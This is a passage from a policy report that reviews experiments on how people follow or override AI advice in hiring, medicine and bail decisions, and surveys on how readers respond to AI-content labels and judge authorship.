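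*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a person with AI would on average score 6.4 points more than a person alone, but 2.3 points less than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The losses came from tasks in which people choose among fixed options, as a loan officer does.

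The result also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In one set of experiments, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. This is a problem for legislators, because organisations have most reason to buy software for tasks at which it beats their staff.

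### A warning that the software might discriminate

The European Commission's research centre tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. They then trained software to predict who would do well. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" version used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

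Next, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The software was unavailable to 460 of them, while 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed the advice as readily as the group with the fair version. Neither group followed it closely. Even when the software put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

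This weak influence still changed the results. Without software, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version that preference disappeared, and with the generic version it became a preference for men. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair version did not remove the existing nationality bias.

The Commission's two descriptions of the experiment can both be true. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Suppose reviewers choose between an equally qualified man and woman 1,000 times, and the software always recommends the man. If that raises his chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%, 50 more women miss out on a job, even though the reviewers appear to be ignoring the software.

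It is less clear that the professionals were making mistakes. They earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned more by always following the software, including the generic version. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. So the experiment partly tested whether people would give up money to avoid discriminating, a choice that a loan officer with a profit target also faces. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override, but doesn't specify when they should.

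### Four minutes for five CVs

In an American experiment, people followed biased software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited participants online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control how biased its recommendations were.

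For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose a white majority 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the software recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. With a moderate bias, modelled on how real language models rank CVs, the software favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Reviewers therefore corrected a little of the extreme bias and none of the moderate bias. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

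The four qualified candidates were about equally good by design, so participants who followed the software never chose anyone worse. That makes the experiment a good test of whether recommendations influence people but a poor test of whether people catch errors, because no single shortlist contained one. The bias appeared only across hundreds of shortlists, so a reviewer looking at one shortlist could not detect it.

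A legal duty to review each decision is badly suited to catching a fault that shows up only in totals. New York City's bias audits have weaknesses, but they do look for that kind of fault. Yet employers seem to rely on individual review. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

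### Doctors and language models

Medicine allows a stricter test because researchers can write cases with known answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let a randomly chosen group use the language model GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, that group scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 gained little from the good advice available to them. In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did improve with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but they still did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

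A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

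The best evidence in favour of human review comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question alone, the doctors saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors were still less accurate than the AI.

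In another trial, the AI's errors rarely misled pathologists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that a pathologist went wrong by adopting its mistake in only 12 of them. The paper presents this as 0.2% of all readings. It is also 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, which is still far better than the radiologists did with the planted errors.

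In both of these trials, specialists answered questions that had a correct answer, and the slide or written case gave them most of the information they needed. The AI was also usually right, so even a doctor who followed it too often would do better on average. A loan officer has to predict what a stranger will do over several years, and nobody can look up the answer.

### A judge who saw half the scores

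The best field evidence about a legal decision comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. In a randomly chosen half, the judge saw a computer-generated risk score with a recommendation. In the rest, the computer calculated the score but the judge did not see it.

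The researchers had to work out how many mistakes the judge made, although they did not know the right answers themselves. If the judge demands cash from someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court without it. Random assignment solves much of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 would miss court if released without cash.

1. Without scores, the judge releases 750 people without cash, and 100 of them miss court. The other 100 absentees must be among the 250 who had to pay, so the judge demanded cash from 150 people needlessly. That makes 250 mistakes.
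2. With scores, the judge again releases 750, and 90 miss court. By the same reasoning there are 140 needless demands, which makes 230 mistakes.
3. The scores have prevented 20 mistakes. Nobody knows the figure of 200, but if it were 300 in both groups, the difference would still be 20.

In the trial, the scores made no significant difference to the number of mistakes the judge made. The judge required cash bail from about a quarter of people whether or not the scores were shown. Following the scores automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. The judge disagreed with the scores in about a quarter of the cases where they were shown, and so was a useful check on the software. These results were interim. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted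 Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

The trial also shows that agreement between a judge and the software is weak evidence that the software influenced the decision. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. This supports the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint about Colorado's October draft, which presumed influence whenever a decision matched the software.

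One judge in one county is a narrow basis for a general rule, but broader research has found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, but there is little evidence on when they are right to do so.

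### Conditions that legislators have written down

Several laws and drafts require a reviewer and also specify how she should work. Experiments are more relevant to some of these conditions than to others.

| Condition | Where the law mentions it | Have experiments tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | An option in Colorado's August draft, as evidence for the lender | Partly |
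| Seeing the primary evidence | Colorado's definition of meaningful human review | Partly |
| Explanations of the output | The same definition, and Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes |
| Training | The same definition, and the British regulator's draft guidance | Only without an untrained group to compare |
| Enough time | Colorado's adopted rules | Not directly |
| Written reasons | Colorado's August draft, for each review | No |

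Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's opinion helps more clearly with proving what changed than with accuracy. Doctors in the 2026 trial improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second, so the order may matter less for accuracy than drafters hope. But Chanda and colleagues could count 110 good changes and 23 bad ones only because each doctor had given an answer beforehand.

Seeing the primary evidence doesn't by itself stop reviewers from accepting a machine's errors. The 27 radiologists could see every mammogram and still went along with wrong suggestions. Evidence chosen by the machine may even make reviewers more likely to accept its errors. When doctors had been right and the dermatology AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. The researchers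 did not vary the sources at random, so doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, a loan reviewer should read the bank statements directly, because a chatbot that wrongly recommends refusal can probably find a line in them that seems to justify it.

Explaining a machine's output has helped reviewers less than researchers hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference across the 106 experiments. In a study summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining its output did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The European professionals could see how the software graded each characteristic, including gender, but still moved towards its preferences.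 Explanations may be more useful to refused applicants, who have a reason to look for mistakes.

Doctors in the Pakistani trial were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of AI training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, since every doctor had taken it. Knowledge of the subject looks more promising. The most experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that those with more advanced training had about a tenth of the odds of being swayed by AI, although the sample was tiny. Statutes tend to ask for training in how the software works, but this evidence suggests that a lender would do better to choose a reviewer who knows a lot about lending.

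Time is the most intuitive condition but has the least evidence behind it. Green has pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Wilson and colleagues limited every participant to four minutes to imitate real recruiters, so their experiment can't show how much the limit mattered. People defer more when an output is harder to check, which suggests that a fixed number of minutes per file would be enough for easy files but not for difficult ones.

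The effects of holding reviewers accountable are mostly unknown. Green's review lists written reasons for overriding software among the measures that researchers had yet to evaluate. A rule that requires a written explanation only when reviewers disagree with the software could encourage them to agree, because agreeing is faster. Colorado's August draft avoided this by requiring a written justification for every review.

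A seventh condition, missing from these laws, is that reviewers should find out how their decisions turned out. The European professionals complained that they had no such feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments have underrated people because participants rarely get a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. In lending, though, feedback is lopsided. An officer who overrules a refusal will eventually learn whether the applicant repaid, but if she wrongly confirms one, she will never hear about it. Her only visible mistakes are therefore approved loans that go unpaid, which gives her a reason to stop overruling the software's refusals.

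### Planted errors and real caseloads

The machine advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than it is in most offices. It was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, but in only 2% of the pathologists' readings, where no errors were planted. A caseworker who sees one bad refusal in 50 files may be less alert than a volunteer who sees one in three, but she may also know her software much better than a volunteer who first saw it ten minutes ago. The damage measured in the experiments is therefore a poor estimate of the damage in a bank, and could overstate or understate it.

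Wilson and colleagues paid each participant $8.65 for about 25 minutes. The participants would never meet the candidates, answer to a manager or defend a choice in court, and most had little or no hiring experience. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant across their experiments, which is somewhat reassuring, but none of those participants had a backlog of files to clear.

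*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a further obstacle for a refused applicant. Telling whether bias distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, and people often disagree about that, for instance over what counts as fair hiring. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove such bias for now. An expert could tell a judge that the Dublin lender's reviewer saw the chatbot's recommendation first, had three minutes per file and never learned how her cases turned out. The judge could reasonably conclude that her reviews were unreliable, but would still not know whether she was wrong about this applicant.

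## Experiments and surveys on AI labels and on where people draw the line

The labels that disclosure laws require are useful only if people understand them. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people the same posts and articles with and without a label, and by asking them what the labels mean.

### What the words mean to readers

Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a survey of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person got one of nine terms at random, read descriptions of 20 kinds of content, and said whether the term applied to each. People mostly applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" to content made with AI. They mostly applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. "Edited" and "synthetic" did not fit either group well.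 Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of the other languages associated it with automation.

A legislature therefore needs different words to warn people about deception than to reveal how something was made. The nine terms in the survey did not include "AI-assisted" or "AI-modified", so the results don't show whether people would apply those two consistently.

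A label's wording also affects how much people believe a post. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social-media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Every image was misleading, so the experiments didn't test how labels affect belief in posts with accurate images.

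### True headlines lose credibility too

In the first experiment in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 headlines, half of them true, either for accuracy or for how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated also lost credibility.

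In the second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated".

| What participants were told "AI-generated" meant | Effect of the label on ratings (six-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant effect |
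| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who got no definition of the label reacted almost the same way as those told that AI had done everything. The experiment is the best evidence that readers treat AI assistance differently from full generation, although the effects were small and everyone saw the word "generated". The finding is a problem for the EU's voluntary code on labelling, which requires only the letters "AI" on pictures, video and text. A reader who sees that label above an article that a journalist wrote and a chatbot reworked will probably assume that the chatbot wrote it all.

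Newer studies mostly find a small effect or none. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on 3,861 people in the United Kingdom, reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which were about as persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people very short stories and found that the author label made no reliable difference to how much they enjoyed them, though readers thought the stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write.

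A Canadian survey, The Dais' *Human or AI*, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a label that covered the whole screen until the user dismissed it significantly reduced exposure. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, an AI label on science posts made false claims more believable and correct ones less so. Wittenberg and colleagues found the opposite for false claims with images, so the science-post result needs repeating before anyone bases a law on it.

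### The price of admitting it

Labels also affect what readers think of the person who used the AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. Its 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

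Writers lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. A writer who stays silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%, and for ordinary prose it is probably far below that. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no default penalty for unlabelled posts that AI had refined. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants trusted the AI's text more than the professionals' text, but trusted text labelled "human" more than text labelled as AI.

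Writers who have to disclose AI use will therefore want to call their work "assisted". Other research suggests that readers respond better to this than to "generated". *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment with research abstracts whose disclosures described different amounts of AI involvement. Abstracts described as human-written and AI-edited got the highest ratings for clarity, and those described as fully AI-written got the lowest for quality and trust. But in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers credited writers with less ownership of an article once they knew that the writers had used AI for editing.

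If a law requires a label for "AI-generated" work but not for "AI-assisted" work, people have an incentive to choose the second description, and readers can't check whether it's accurate. A publisher who had a chatbot write an article and then changed a few sentences could sincerely call the result assisted. The EU's exemption for reviewed text gives less room for this, because the publisher has to show that someone checked the facts, whatever it calls the article.

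### What a missing label suggests

When some pictures carry labels, people may assume that the others are genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six images. A label made an image seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and seeing labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic by roughly 0.05. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of this kind on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be stronger for pictures than for text.

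With those figures, labelling one fake cancels the extra credibility of five unlabelled fakes. If platforms label fewer than about 17 of every 100 fakes, people would believe the fakes slightly more on average than if there were no labels. This assumes that unlabelled pictures gain the same credibility however few labels people see, which is doubtful, since someone who rarely sees a label may draw no conclusion from its absence.

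Platforms seem to be slightly above that level. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "war", "migrants" and "trump". In a sample of 400 resulting posts, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had platform labels.

A high legal threshold for labelling creates the same problem even if everyone obeys the law. If the newspaper's software removes a protester's placard from the photograph of the mayor, and the law requires a label only for wholly generated scenes, readers who are used to labels may take the picture as untouched. Lowering the threshold would reduce that error, but more honest pictures would carry a label and lose credibility. Going by the German figures, a label lowers the credibility of an honest picture about five times as much as a missing label raises that of an altered one.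 But a voter deceived by a fake may suffer more than a voter who doubts a real picture, so legislators can't set the threshold from that ratio alone.

Even perfect labelling would have side effects. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people, each of whom judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. They also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. A law that requires labels on AI images would therefore help someone who puts a false caption on a real photograph of an old flood.

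### How much help an author can have

Research mostly shows that perceived authorship declines gradually, which gives legal drafters little help in finding a natural threshold, such as a point at which most people stop calling someone the author. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites work by Formosa and colleagues, who found that people credit a creator with less authorship and less responsibility as outside help increases. This did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI.

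People also use different criteria from the U.S. Copyright Office. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) reviews studies in which people judged ownership by originality, effort and control, not just by how much the person and the machine had each done. The Copyright Office gives no weight to effort, so many people would probably give Jason Allen more credit for his 624 prompts than it did.

People are less reliable when they judge their own work. In experiments for *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), people who wrote postcards with AI did not feel they owned the AI's text but still declared themselves its authors. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reports that writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human helper. These habits are a problem for copyright registration, which depends on applicants describing their own contribution. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that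 few studies have compared what writers claim with what they actually contributed.

There seem to be few surveys asking lawyers or judges how much human input makes someone an author, and few experiments on when a decision counts as a machine's. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) asked members of the public whether the user, the AI model and the company behind it were each an author, but deliberately left them to interpret the relevant factors. Researchers could easily adapt the method to lending by describing a loan officer who read all, some or none of the bank statements before following the software's recommendation, and asking a panel of lawyers in each case whether she or the software had decided.

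### Two people, one post

Rijsbosch and colleagues also measured how often informed people agree on how to classify a post, which few researchers have done for AI labels. Three of them turned the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines into written instructions and practised on other posts. Two of the three then independently classified each of about 450 posts.

They first decided whether a post was generated or manipulated, and then whether it was a deepfake. On the second question they gave the same answer 84.3% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people guessing at random would sometimes match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

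κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Their kappa was 0.68, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With raw agreement of 84.3%, that implies chance agreement of about 50.6%. Kappa was lower on two parts of the legal definition, at 0.58 for whether the subject was "existing" and 0.55 for whether the content resembled it.

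So two trained people who had written the instructions together still disagreed about one post in six. Discussion did not seem to help much, since agreement on the deepfake question had already been 85.2% in a trial round of 50 posts, before the three coders talked through their disagreements. Officials in different countries, who have not practised together, would probably do worse.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than vague wording. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute part of it to mistakes, and because they could see only the finished post, they sometimes had to guess what the software had done. But they found the line "highly subjective" for partly generated pictures and for videos that mixed several segments, where vagueness should matter most. A better test would tell a larger panel of raters exactly what the software changed and score their answers with Dong and colleagues'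 measure of ambiguity.

### What people want labelled

Readers want more disclosure than the law requires. Altay and Gilardi asked participants which uses of AI in news deserved a label, on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for a label averaged 5.77 for articles written entirely by AI and 5.09 for most other uses, such as writing a first draft. EU law requires no visible label in either case if a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers may accept that exemption once someone explains it, since the label's effect disappeared when they learned that a journalist had been involved.

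Opinions on pictures are more divided. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people from Europe and the United States. Most thought that all AI-generated images should carry a label, but participants found partly edited images harder to judge. A few saw no need to label minor edits such as filters, while others wanted a label on every AI edit. Some suggested separate labels, such as "edited with AI", though one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

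Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on photographs in 2024, and users complained when it appeared on their own photographs after small changes such as extending a background, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*. Meta revised the label. The EU's exemption for standard editing should prevent some of these complaints, but it depends partly on whether an edit changes a picture's meaning. The focus-group participants who wanted a label on every AI edit said they wanted it because that is hard to judge.
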